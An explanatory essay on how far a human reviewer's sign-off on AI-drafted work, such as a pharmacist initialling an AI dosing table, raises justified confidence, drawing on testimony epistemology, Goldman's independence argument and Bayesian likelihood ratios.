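# When a Human Reviewer's Sign-off Is Evidence That AI Work Is Correct

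## What does a reviewer's sign-off say, and to whom?

Human review is a common safeguard for AI output. A human reviewer (some writers say "verifier") examines something an AI system has produced and approves or rejects it. The recorded approval is a sign-off, such as initials on a chart, a click in a software tool, or a signature under a report. People who later depend on the work are relying parties. Most of them see the sign-off but not the review, and each has to decide how far to believe the work given that sign-off.

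Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft a dosing table for an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The table gives a dose in milligrams for each range of body weight and level of kidney function. A pharmacist approves the table and initials it. A few nights later, a nurse looks up the dose for a 62-kilogram patient with poor kidney function. She cannot check it, because she has neither the reference works nor the time, and nobody has trained her to derive a dose from kidney function. She can judge it only by the number itself, the pharmacist's initials, and her knowledge that an AI drafted the table.

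If the hospital's AI software usually gets such tables right, she had fair reason to believe this one before any pharmacist opened it. The pharmacist's initials are new evidence only if they give her further reason to believe it.

### Four things an approval can mean

The pharmacist's initials fit at least four statements.

- "I redid this." He worked out the doses himself and then compared his figures with the AI's.
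- "I looked and found no mistake." He read the table through, perhaps dwelt on a few cells, and nothing struck him as wrong.
- "I trust this tool." He has had good experience with the software and let the table through on that ground.
- "I accept responsibility." He will answer for the table if it harms someone.

He may mean several of these at once, but he can't specify which in a box for initials. "I redid this" and "I looked and found no mistake" both describe work he did on this table, though neither specifies how many of the cells he covered. "I trust this tool" describes his attitude to the software. "I accept responsibility" is a commitment about the future, which he could make without reading any of the table.

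Hospitals had this problem long before AI. In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) point out that nurses and researchers use "double checking" for activities that have little in common. One is calculation, which produces new information, as when a second nurse works out an infusion rate. Another is comparing two sources, such as the label on a bag and the prescription. A third is what they call a plausibility review, in which the nurse compares nothing and uses her own knowledge to notice, say, that a drug needs a different carrier solution. Each activity is suited to catching different errors. If the pharmacist compares the AI's table with a published one cell by cell, he will find copying errors, but he may miss that the published table was for children. A plausibility review could catch that but miss a dose that is 15 per cent too high.

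*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a full "I redid this" check for chemotherapy. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then returns to the order, recalculates the dose without knowing the pharmacist's result, and compares the two. The guidance also warns that some staff see the procedure as little more than a second signature or biometric scan that lets the work proceed, and that many see its main purpose as sharing responsibility. The chart record could look the same in all of these cases.

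Programmers have gone further than most professions in giving different approvals different names. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, takes in changes ("patches") from many contributors, and its rules define tags that people attach to a patch. Gerrit's *Signed-off-by* lists these tags in its copy of an older version of the rules. "Signed-off-by", despite its name, certifies only that the signer wrote the patch or has the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. "Tested-by" means that the named person ran the patch successfully in some environment. "Acked-by" is a looser record of acceptance, and may cover only the part of the patch that touches the signer's own code. With "Reviewed-by", the signer states that they did a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter and believe the patch is sound, but does not guarantee that it will work in any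 given situation.

A maintainer who reads "Tested-by" therefore knows roughly what happened, which is more than the nurse knows. Still, AI has put some strain on the scheme. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The submitter who signs off on such code now has a duty to review it, but the certificate behind the line still concerns only licensing and origin. Kozlowski's *[PATCH v2] docs*, a change to the rules from May 2026, clarifies that "Reviewed-by" is restricted to a person with a known identity who has done the work, on the grounds that tools cannot make statements or take responsibility. Five days later, Corbet (2026) wrote in *Re*, a reply on the kernel's mailing list, that he had applied the change.

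Outside the kernel, a programmer's approval often comes without any such label. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who review pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code. The reviewers said they approve AI-written changes on different grounds: passing tests, their own reasoning through the critical cases, running the code locally, or rewriting part of it to see whether they get the same behaviour. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate claims the AI generated from evidence a human has validated. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced research results, has a similar rule. Its users may write "proved" only where there is a general proof or an exact certificate, "checked on examples" where someone tried instances, and "numerically supported" where the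 support is approximate computation. On the ward, this rule would replace the initials with something like "recalculated all cells for adults under 70 kg; read the rest".

Even with a label that precise, a reader can't know what the pharmacist checked the table against. Frederickson's November 2026 conference abstract, *Distinguishing Verification From Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, is a conceptual analysis with no data. It defines verification as checking whether an output matches a target someone has already specified, and judgment as choosing that target. The pharmacist verifies when he confirms that the doses follow the hospital's chosen formula, and judges when he decides that, for these patients, a dose too low to clear the infection is a worse error than one that strains the kidneys. A nurse who reads "approved" cannot tell whether he considered that trade-off himself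 or accepted the one in the draft.

A sign-off can also mislead when it stays on a document that has changed since the review. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* observes that a good review protects nobody if a different version then leaves the organisation. If someone regenerates the table in March and leaves the February initials at the foot, the nurse is relying on a review of the earlier table.

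The initials also have more than one reader. GPhC's *Position statement* (2026), from the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacists and pharmacies in Britain, holds pharmacists personally accountable for their decisions when they use AI and expects them to be able to justify those decisions. An inspector can therefore use the initials to identify who must explain the table. The nurse wants to know whether 350 milligrams is right, and the initials can be of little help with that unless accountability also makes pharmacists check more carefully, which is an empirical question.

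### This table and the tool in general

The pharmacist might tell the nurse something about this table, or something about the software that produced it.

Suppose the software gets 95 tables in 100 right, and the pharmacist, who knows this from the hospital's own tests, approves everything it produces. A nurse who had never heard of the software learns from his initials that a competent person thinks it good enough to use, but a nurse who already knew the 95 per cent figure learns nothing. His approval can't help either nurse avoid the five bad tables, because they carry the same initials as the good ones. If he had examined each table and sent some back, the approved tables would be more accurate than the software's output as a whole.

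The GPhC's expectations follow this distinction. It expects pharmacists to review the outputs of AI tools for accuracy, which concerns the individual table, and pharmacy owners to carry out due diligence on the tools and monitor them, which concerns the software. The GPhC does not assess the safety or technical performance of AI products; the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates many of those meant for healthcare as medical devices. Published tests also concern the software. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available language models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous kidney replacement therapy. A hospital can use a study like that to judge how much to trust such models for similar questions, but the nurse cannot use it to determine whether the cell she is looking at is correct.

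### Testimony

Philosophers call it testimony when someone believes something because another person says so. The term is broader than its legal use and includes a stranger's directions, a textbook and a pharmacist's initials. The main dispute is about what entitles the hearer to believe.

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global version, which requires reasons to think testimony in general is reliable, from a local version, which requires reasons to think this speaker is reliable on this occasion. A local reductionist would ask the nurse what she herself has seen of this pharmacist's work on tables of this kind. The view guards against gullibility, but critics reply that it asks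 too much. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel knows next to nothing about that person, yet still seems justified in believing the answer.

Anti-reductionists (the encyclopedia calls them non-reductionists) hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it that nothing else cancels. One argument for this view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that testimony is like perception, and people trust their eyes without first proving that they work. The standard objection is again gullibility, and one example used to support it has new relevance now that machines write. In the example, aliens drop a notebook containing what appears to be a report in English that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be odd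 because the finder has no idea what sort of process produced the words.

Both positions are about the hearer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that they leave open whether an AI, as a speaker, can assert anything at all. But the nurse is hearing from a pharmacist who passes on what a machine produced, and we can't settle her case with either position until we know what such a speaker contributes.

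A reductionist requires the nurse to have positive reasons to trust the pharmacist. She may have excellent ones, all drawn from years in which he worked out doses himself. If he is now relaying the software's figures, those reasons bear on his honesty and his competence at a task he did not perform. She would need further reasons to trust the software or his ability to catch its errors. An anti-reductionist has to decide whether the default right to believe a speaker covers content that the speaker merely forwards, and whether learning that an AI wrote it and he approved it with little scrutiny is a reason for doubt that removes the right.

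The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes informants from mere sources of information, a distinction that *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies to AI. It helps to separate the things the nurse is trusting. People ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know, but they ask only whether a mere source, such as a thermometer, is calibrated. When someone reads a thermometer aloud, the listener depends on the instrument as well as the reader's honesty and eyesight, so even an honest reader can report the wrong temperature. A pharmacist who relays a table of doses without examining it is in the reader's position, while one who recalculates the doses is an informant about them.

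Some philosophers deny that the machine testifies at all. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an act, and that only a moral agent, someone whom others can hold responsible, can give reasons in this sense. An AI's output therefore leaves a gap where testimony should be. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It argues that they inherit the products of human testimony without the standing of a witness, though the output may be reviewed and corrected once a person or institution takes it up. If the machine doesn't testify, the pharmacist is the first person in the chain to vouch for the doses, but he may still have no grounds of his own for believing they are correct.

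On what the encyclopedia calls the inheritance view, the nurse's belief is justified by whatever evidence justifies the pharmacist's. If he recalculated, she inherits a calculation she could not have done, but if he only trusted the tool, she inherits trust she could have had without him. The view is contested. Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook, and argues that the pupils come to know something their teacher does not believe. Her case suggests that a pharmacist with no opinion of his own could still leave the nurse with knowledge, provided the tool is good. Her knowledge would then come from the tool's reliability, and his approval might add nothing.

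### Updating in odds form

Whether the nurse may believe the table is one matter, and how much more confident the initials should make her is another. For the second there is a standard piece of arithmetic, a form of Bayes' theorem. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of one in three is odds of 1 to 2. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

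new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a car won't start, and in the driver's experience a flat battery is the cause one time in three, so the prior odds are 1 to 2. She tries the headlights and they are dim. Headlights are dim 80 per cent of the time with a flat battery and 10 per cent of the time with any other fault, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The new odds are 8 to 2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent. If the headlights had been bright, the ratio would have been 20 to 90 and the probability would have fallen to 10 per cent. Now a passenger says it must be the battery, as he does whenever a car fails to start. However sure he sounds, his remark is as likely with a flat battery as without one, so the ratio is 1 and the odds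 don't change.

The nurse's prior odds that the table is correct include everything she knows about the AI. The sign-off multiplies those odds by how often this pharmacist approves a correct table, divided by how often he approves a wrong one. If he redid the work, he would approve a wrong table only if he made a matching mistake or misread the comparison, so the ratio can be large. If he only looked the table over and found nothing, the ratio depends on how visible the error would be. He may spot a misplaced decimal point, but he probably won't notice a slightly short interval between doses. If he trusts the tool and signs whatever it produces, the ratio is 1 and his sign-off adds no evidence. Accepting responsibility affects the ratio only through the checking it leads him to do.

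In this case, the dispute about testimony is over what ratio the nurse may assume before she knows anything about how this pharmacist works. An anti-reductionist can let her start well above 1. A reductionist will want her to justify that number, which is hard because she sees only the tables the pharmacist approves, and his approvals look the same whether he rejects one table in ten or none.

Asking him may not settle it either, because of automation bias, which *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations. A person with this bias accepts a machine's output instead of checking it. A pharmacist can sincerely report that he looked and found no mistake when he mostly trusted the tool.

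## When does a second opinion that agrees add evidence?

If the pharmacist agreed with the software's dose of 350 milligrams only because he trusts the software, his agreement may give the nurse with the dosing table no evidence beyond the software's recommendation.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman faced the same difficulty when he asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He offers two cases against siding with whichever expert has more colleagues in agreement. In the first, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, solely because he believes it. In the second, a rumour passes from person to person, and a hearer who knows that each of them accepted it uncritically gains nothing from hearing it a third or fourth time.

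The followers' agreement adds nothing to what the guru said, even though each follower is as reliable as he is. They hold exactly his beliefs on the subject, so if he is right nine times in ten, so are they. Unreliability therefore can't explain both cases, though the gossips may be unreliable.

### One believer and two

Goldman's explanation uses the likelihood ratio. Call the claim H, the guru X and the follower Y, and read P(A | B) as "the probability of A given B". A novice who learns that X believes H should multiply her odds by

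P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If she learns that X and Y both believe it, she should multiply by this instead:

P(X and Y believe H | H is true) ÷ P(X and Y believe H | H is false)

Counting heads would be a sound policy if the ratio for two believers were always larger than the ratio for one. To see whether it is, split the joint probabilities. The chance that both believe H is the chance that X does, multiplied by the chance that Y does given that X does. Splitting the top and the bottom in this way, and regrouping, gives

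ratio for both = ratio for X alone × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)]

The terms in square brackets are everything Y contributes. If Y follows X blindly, Y believes H whenever X does, whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the brackets are 1. They cancel, leaving the novice with the ratio for X alone.

The cancellation holds even if Y follows X only some of the time. Suppose X, the guru, believes 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 4. If Y goes along with him 80 per cent of the time, at random, both believe 64 per cent of the true claims and 16 per cent of the false ones, and the ratio is still 4. If Y goes along only 40 per cent of the time, the figures are 32 and 8 per cent, and the ratio is again 4. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector, meaning someone who is just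 as likely to follow X's opinion when it is false as when it is true.

In the hospital example, the software's draft stands in for X's belief and the pharmacist's sign-off for Y's. The quantity in the brackets is the likelihood ratio of the sign-off. Suppose the software produces 1,000 tables, 950 of them correct, and the pharmacist approves four in five without regard to their content. He approves 760 correct tables and 40 wrong ones, so the approved tables are 95 per cent correct, the same as the whole batch, even though he sent back 200.

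### How a second opinion gains weight

Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman says that Y is then at least partly conditionally independent of X. Full conditional independence means that once the truth is known, neither opinion helps to predict the other.

This differs from independence in the everyday statistical sense, where knowing X's opinion would not help us predict Y's. Two good eyewitnesses are not independent in that sense, because they usually agree as a result of having seen the same event. For the same reason, a nurse can learn little from the pharmacist's rate of agreement with the software alone. If 95 per cent of the software's tables are correct, a pharmacist who checks every cell perfectly will have the same approval rate as one who approves 95 per cent of tables at random.

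Goldman describes two ways Y could meet the condition. Y may reach the belief independently of X, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. If X misperceived the event, Y may have seen it correctly. Alternatively, Y may start from X's reasons but examine them, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Either way, if X had made a mistake, Y could have avoided it.

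A pharmacist reaches the dose by a separate route if he calculates it from the patient's weight and kidney function without using the software's draft. He examines the software's reasons if he reads its derivation, checks whether the underlying data came from adults and whether the formula holds for patients on dialysis, and signs once he is satisfied on both points.

A pharmacist who is persuaded by the software's reasoning may still have decided for himself. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes direct from indirect influence. An expert is under direct influence if she accepts a hypothesis simply because a colleague accepts it. If she hears the colleague's reasoning, analyses it with her own knowledge and is convinced, the influence is indirect and she has still decided for herself. Her opinion remains statistically dependent on her colleague's, but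 Wright doesn't think this dependence settles how much their agreement is worth as evidence.

Wright's argument is about groups, but it applies to a pair. He examines a purported proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to truth. The proof treats autonomy as statistical independence and assumes that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Less independent groups agree more often overall, so under that assumption all their extra agreement must be on false hypotheses. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the result reverses. Independence alone therefore can't show that agreement is trustworthy. In Wright's own account, experts with different skills and knowledge bring more critical viewpoints to a hypothesis, so they are less likely to accept it in error. He thinks ten identical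 experts deciding separately would be more like one check of the same evidence repeated ten times.

A novice may not know how Y reached the belief. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, she may assume that the two opinions are linked only through the truth, which would let her count Y's agreement as further evidence by default. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from a common third party, and that novices can know this. The default looks even weaker for AI review, because the reviewer usually has the AI's answer in front of him.

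### Coady's objection: deferring to the right source

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's explanation. He says the "non-independence principle", his name for the idea that wholly dependent opinions add no evidence, is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

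According to Alves and Posselt in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, Coady takes Goldman to assume that the probabilities are constant. But these probabilities measure how far it is rational to believe something on given evidence, and Y's agreement is new evidence that may change how reliable the novice should think X is.

In Coady's example, a newcomer to a city hears a forecast of a cold day, then finds that sensible local people believe it purely because this forecaster said so. They know the forecaster's record. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, and if so, their deference is evidence that this forecaster is worth believing. If they had ignored the forecast and studied the sky themselves, their opinions might have been weaker evidence for her.

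Such people are called meta-experts, meaning they can identify who has expertise, whether or not they have it themselves. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to believe. Their choice gives a layperson reason to believe the same colleagues, even against a minority who had each worked through the evidence alone.

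This objection is serious in the hospital too. If the pharmacist has no time to check a table but spent a month comparing four dosing programs before choosing one, the nurse might do better to rely on the program he chose than on arithmetic he does at the end of a night shift.

Goldman's algebra holds despite the objection. If the novice thinks Y equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong, the terms cancel, whatever kind of probability she is using. But Coady's newcomer doesn't know how good the forecaster is, so she shouldn't think the local people equally likely to agree either way. If the forecast is correct, the forecaster is more likely to be good, and a good forecaster is more likely to have won the local people's trust. Given what she knows, they are therefore more likely to agree with a correct forecast than with a wrong one, even though none of them has looked at the sky.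 So a person can defer completely to a source without being a non-discriminating reflector for a relying party who knows less about that source.

### Lackey on autonomous dependence

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the case of the schoolteacher and evolution, argued in 2013 that an opinion can rest completely on someone else's and still add support, provided the dependence is autonomous. A person depends autonomously on a source when she assesses its reliability, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares what it tells her with what she already believes. Lackey regards this as the minimum for forming a belief rationally. Someone who depends non-autonomously believes whatever the source says, much as a very young child believes its parents.

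Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with three food analysts. Catarina and Daniel test a pizza that made a person with coeliac disease ill. Catarina finds traces of gluten, and Daniel finds none. Abigail wasn't there, but she hears both explanations, knows Catarina's work and sides with her. On Lackey's view, Abigail adds weight to Catarina's side, even if she takes Catarina's word about this pizza without testing it herself. She wouldn't take Catarina's word about everything, because she would have rejected a finding that clashed with what she knows about food analysis. She also has her own evidence of Catarina's competence, which would stand even if Catarina began to doubt herself. And she takes responsibility for the finding by asserting it.

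Lackey agrees that the opinions of the guru's followers add no evidence, but she thinks their irrationality is enough to explain why. People who would believe the guru whatever he said don't meet the minimum for rational belief, so they are neither experts nor the equals of the people whose agreement is in question. If she is right, the guru case doesn't support a general rule about dependence among competent people.

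A pharmacist who signs without recalculating may well be more like Abigail than like a follower of the guru. As in any plausibility review, his knowledge of the drug works as the same kind of filter, so his initials are some evidence against gross errors.

### Barnett's exam

In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett defends the idea that completely dependent opinions add nothing, and tries to keep what is right in Lackey's objection. In his main example, a student who can't do a question on a logic exam looks at the answers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has put "not-p", and Beth and Chad have put "p". Their answers favour p by two to one, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth.

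Barnett first questions Lackey's view that a blind copier's agreement adds no evidence because the copier is irrational. Calling two people equals can mean that they are equally likely to be rational or that they are equally likely to be right. If Chad blindly copies Beth, he is less rational than she is but exactly as accurate. So if we define equals by accuracy, Chad's irrationality can't explain why his agreement adds nothing, and we need his dependence on Beth to explain it. Barnett concedes that this doesn't refute Lackey, who defines equals by rationality.

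He then describes a case in which everyone is rational. There are two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and one from its strut. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody can misapply either. Dawn uses head movements and judges a chicken female. Millions of people use the strut and judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should split her confidence evenly between male and female. If Dawn were absent, the onlooker should be 90 per cent confident that the bird is male, whether one person had judged its strut or a million had. The strut-watchers' opinions count as one even though none of them copied anyone and they may never have met.

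If the pharmacist reviewing the table recalculates it using the software's formula, his agreement is evidence that neither he nor the software made an arithmetic error, but not that the formula suits these patients, however careful he was.

An onlooker could have foreseen both Chad's agreement and the strut-watchers'. Barnett defines Chad's opinion as completely dependent on Beth's if, setting aside what Chad actually concluded, it is rational to be certain that he would arrive at his opinion given that she arrived at hers. When this condition holds, the two opinions together provide exactly as much evidence as Beth's alone. Because the definition refers to what an evaluator could predict, the same sign-off can provide evidence to one relying party and no evidence to another who knows the reviewer's habits.

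Blind copying is the simplest case that meets the definition. If Chad blindly copies Beth, her answer determines his, just as the software's output determines what a pharmacist signs if he signs everything.

The value of double-checking depends on whether it ever changes an answer. If Chad checks each answer he copies from Beth but is known never to alter one, his agreement is as certain as if he hadn't checked. Likewise, a sign-off from a pharmacist who spends twenty minutes on every table but would never send one back is no better evidence than one from a pharmacist who signs without reading. Now suppose Chad has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting each of Beth's mistakes, and never spoils a correct answer. His agreement is then evidence, because he might have disagreed. If Beth is right on five questions in six, she gets ten answers out of twelve right, and Chad corrects one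 of the two wrong ones on average. They agree on eleven answers, ten of them correct, so the student's confidence in a shared answer rises from 83 to 91 per cent. By Barnett's calculation, it would have risen to 96 per cent if Chad had worked separately, with Beth's accuracy and full conditional independence.

Agreement can be even stronger evidence if Beth and Chad have complementary skills. If they almost never make mistakes in the same area, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer, and Barnett puts the student's confidence between 96 and 100 per cent. A pharmacist who is weak at arithmetic but quick to notice an unsuitable drug could therefore be a valuable reviewer for software with the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

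In the version with random noise, Chad rolls a die. On a six he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not. Barnett still judges his opinion worthless to anyone who has seen Beth's, because it adds only information about the die. So unpredictability is not enough to give an opinion weight. Chad is Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, since he follows Beth with a probability of five in six whether or not she is right. A pharmacist who sends back one table in six to look diligent, regardless of what is in it, is doing the same thing.

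In another variation, Beth writes her confidence beside each answer. Chad copies her answer when she is 90 per cent confident, her highest level, and otherwise works the problem himself. Barnett concludes that we should assess individual opinions for dependence, rather than the people who hold them. Some AI tools display a confidence score, and a reviewer might accept the high-scoring outputs and examine only the rest. His initials would then be evidence on the tables the software scored low but add none on those it scored high, and he would miss any mistakes in the high-scoring tables.

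Barnett also considers a case where Chad agrees because Beth's argument convinced him. Barnett asks how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. These are the two probabilities in Goldman's brackets, in ordinary words. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have agreed either way, his agreement adds little evidence. Similarly, a reviewer's agreement with an AI's explanation adds little if a fluent explanation of a wrong answer would have convinced the reviewer just as easily.

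### Vouching for the tool

Lackey's view seems strongest when Chad never looks at Beth's reasoning but checks how reliable she is, and copies her only because she passes. His agreement then appears to be both predictable and informative. Barnett replies that this depends on whether the student knows how Chad's assessment turned out. If she doesn't, she couldn't have been certain that he would agree, so she learns from his agreement that he probably judged Beth reliable. If she already knows that he approved of Beth, his agreement on this question adds nothing. His approval is still a reason to trust Beth, but she would have the same reason if Chad fell ill and missed the exam.

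By the same reasoning, a nurse can learn something from the signature of a pharmacist who has tested the software but doesn't check individual tables. Suppose that hospitals use good and poor dosing programs in equal numbers. A good program gets 95 tables in 100 right, and a poor one gets 60. A nurse who can't tell which kind her hospital has should be 77.5 per cent confident in a table. Suppose she also knows that the pharmacist tests every program, then signs every table from good programs and none from poor ones. When she sees his initials on a table, her confidence should rise to 95 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.5.

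The next morning there is another table with the same initials. She already knows that the program is a good one and could have predicted the initials, so she stays at 95 per cent, and she should still be there at the four-hundredth table. If his vetting is fallible and he lets one poor program in five through, his first sign-off takes her to about 89 per cent and the later ones still leave her there, because they all rest on the same judgement about the program. The hospital could give her the same evidence by posting his test results and leaving every table unsigned.

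Later sign-offs can add a little more evidence if he keeps watching the program and would stop signing if he heard of a fault, because each new set of initials then shows that he hasn't heard of one. But this evidence, too, is about the program. To give the nurse evidence about the cell she is reading, he has to do something whose outcome could depend on whether that cell is right.

### What remains in dispute

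Some of the disagreement is about the word "dependent". Lackey judges dependence by what a belief is based on, so Abigail depends completely on Catarina. Because Abigail still adds support, Lackey concludes that the principle is false. Barnett judges dependence by what an onlooker could have predicted. If the person with coeliac disease couldn't be sure that Abigail would find Catarina trustworthy, Abigail was only partly dependent and the principle holds. Lackey and Barnett agree that Abigail adds some support in that situation.

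Barnett's and Lackey's views differ when the relying party already knows how the vetting went. For Barnett, the act of agreeing then adds no evidence of its own. Lackey's argument suggests that it does, because Abigail is still filtering what she hears and taking responsibility for what she asserts. Barnett can accept that filtering adds evidence, as long as Abigail might have rejected this particular claim. Taking responsibility for a claim adds further evidence only if it changes how people check.

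Goldman and Coady also disagree about what a novice should assume at the start. Goldman says she can't automatically assume that experts are even partly independent of one another, while Coady offers a qualified defence of going by how many experts hold a view. Which of them is right determines whether a nurse who knows nothing about how the pharmacist works should start by giving his initials any weight.

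None of them defends the agreement of someone who would have agreed with any source, whatever it said. Lackey dismisses parroted opinions, and Coady's argument covers only followers who can tell a good source from a bad one. No one in the debate denies that a pharmacist who would probably have caught an error in this table gives the nurse more reason to believe it.

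## How far should a sign-off raise confidence that the work is correct?

How much more reason the pharmacist's initials give the nurse depends on two rates. His detection rate is the share of wrong tables that he rejects, and his false-alarm rate is the share of correct tables that he rejects. He approves everything else, so the likelihood ratio of his sign-off is

ratio = (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − detection rate)

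Suppose the software gets 90 tables in 100 right, so the nurse starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a table is correct. The pharmacist's sign-off multiplies those odds by a ratio, which is the chance that he approves a correct table divided by the chance that he approves a wrong one. He rejects 5 per cent of correct tables. If he also rejects 5 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and she stays at 90 per cent even though he sends back one table in twenty. If he rejects half of the wrong tables, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and her odds rise to 17.1 to 1, a probability of about 94.5 per cent. If he rejects 95 per cent of them, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and she can be about 99.4 per cent confident.

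| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after sign-off, from 90% | Confidence after sign-off, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 99.4% | 99.95% |

A rule of thumb from medical testing treats a ratio above 10 as a large and often conclusive shift in confidence, 5 to 10 as moderate, and 2 to 5 as small but sometimes important. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* applies this rule to laboratory tests for a plant disease. If a pharmacist catches half of all errors, the ratio for their sign-off is just below the "small" range.

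The ratio depends far more on how often the reviewer approves wrong tables than on how often he rejects correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train AI models. One checker it describes, a language model that checked answers to mathematics problems, accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the correct ones, so it was about 2.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2 per cent of correct answers but accepted only 2 per cent of wrong ones, so it was about 30 times as likely to accept a correct answer. Researchers had made the wrong answers in AceMath-7B-RM's test artificially, which may have made them easier to catch. A reviewer with AceMath-7B-RM's error rates would reject a lot of correct work, but his approval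 would be strong evidence.

A nurse who doesn't know how carefully the pharmacist works should average his chances of approving a wrong table. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to catch 95 per cent of wrong tables or 5 per cent, and that he approves 95 per cent of correct tables in either case. His average chance of approving a wrong table is then 50 per cent, so he is only 1.9 times as likely to approve a correct table as a wrong one. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 19 and 1, would wrongly give 10. The possibility that he signs almost everything removes most of the confidence she could gain from the possibility that he is excellent.

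### The effect of the prior

If the software gets 99 tables in 100 right, sign-off by a pharmacist who catches 95 per cent of errors can raise the nurse's confidence in a table only from 99 per cent to 99.95 per cent. A perfect reviewer could add one percentage point. The pharmacist still cuts the errors from one table in 100 to about one in 1,900, so whether the review is worth his time depends on how much a wrong table would harm a patient.

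When correct results are rare, a result that a reliable reviewer has approved can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 new mathematical results and only 100 are correct. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of correct results and 5 per cent of wrong ones will approve 95 correct results and 495 wrong ones, so an approved result has a 16 per cent chance of being correct. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that search for new knowledge, includes this effect. As valid new results become rarer, even a small rate of wrong acceptances can mean that most newly accepted results are wrong.

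These examples keep the reviewer's two rates fixed while the prior changes. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, lists as an advantage of the method that a test's ratio stays the same when the underlying probability of disease changes. But *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that such ratios do vary with the setting, earlier tests and the kind of patient. A reviewer's rates vary too, because some errors are much easier to find than others.

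### Errors the reviewer could have found

The software that is right 90 per cent of the time produces 100 wrong tables in every 1,000. Suppose 60 of those contain slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, and 40 rest on a wrong assumption, such as a formula that doesn't hold for patients on dialysis. The pharmacist catches 90 per cent of the slips but only 10 per cent of the wrong assumptions, and he also rejects 5 per cent of the correct tables.

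He approves 855 correct tables, 6 with slips and 36 with wrong assumptions. About 95 per cent of the approved tables are therefore correct, and about 86 per cent of the remaining errors are wrong assumptions.

Over all errors together, his detection rate is 58 per cent and his ratio is about 2.3, but his sign-off is evidence only against the errors he could have found. Once the nurse sees his initials, the chance of a slip in her table falls from 6 per cent to 0.7 per cent, while the chance of a wrong assumption stays at 4 per cent. He removed 4 of the 40 tables with wrong assumptions, but he also removed about a tenth of all the tables, so the proportion with wrong assumptions hardly changed.

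Even an excellent checker can leave part of the work unchecked. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Gupta and Joshi point out that it certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit they cite, covering five collections of formal problems, reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. When Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't need to check the steps, but she still has to read the statement to see whether it expresses the problem she meant to solve.

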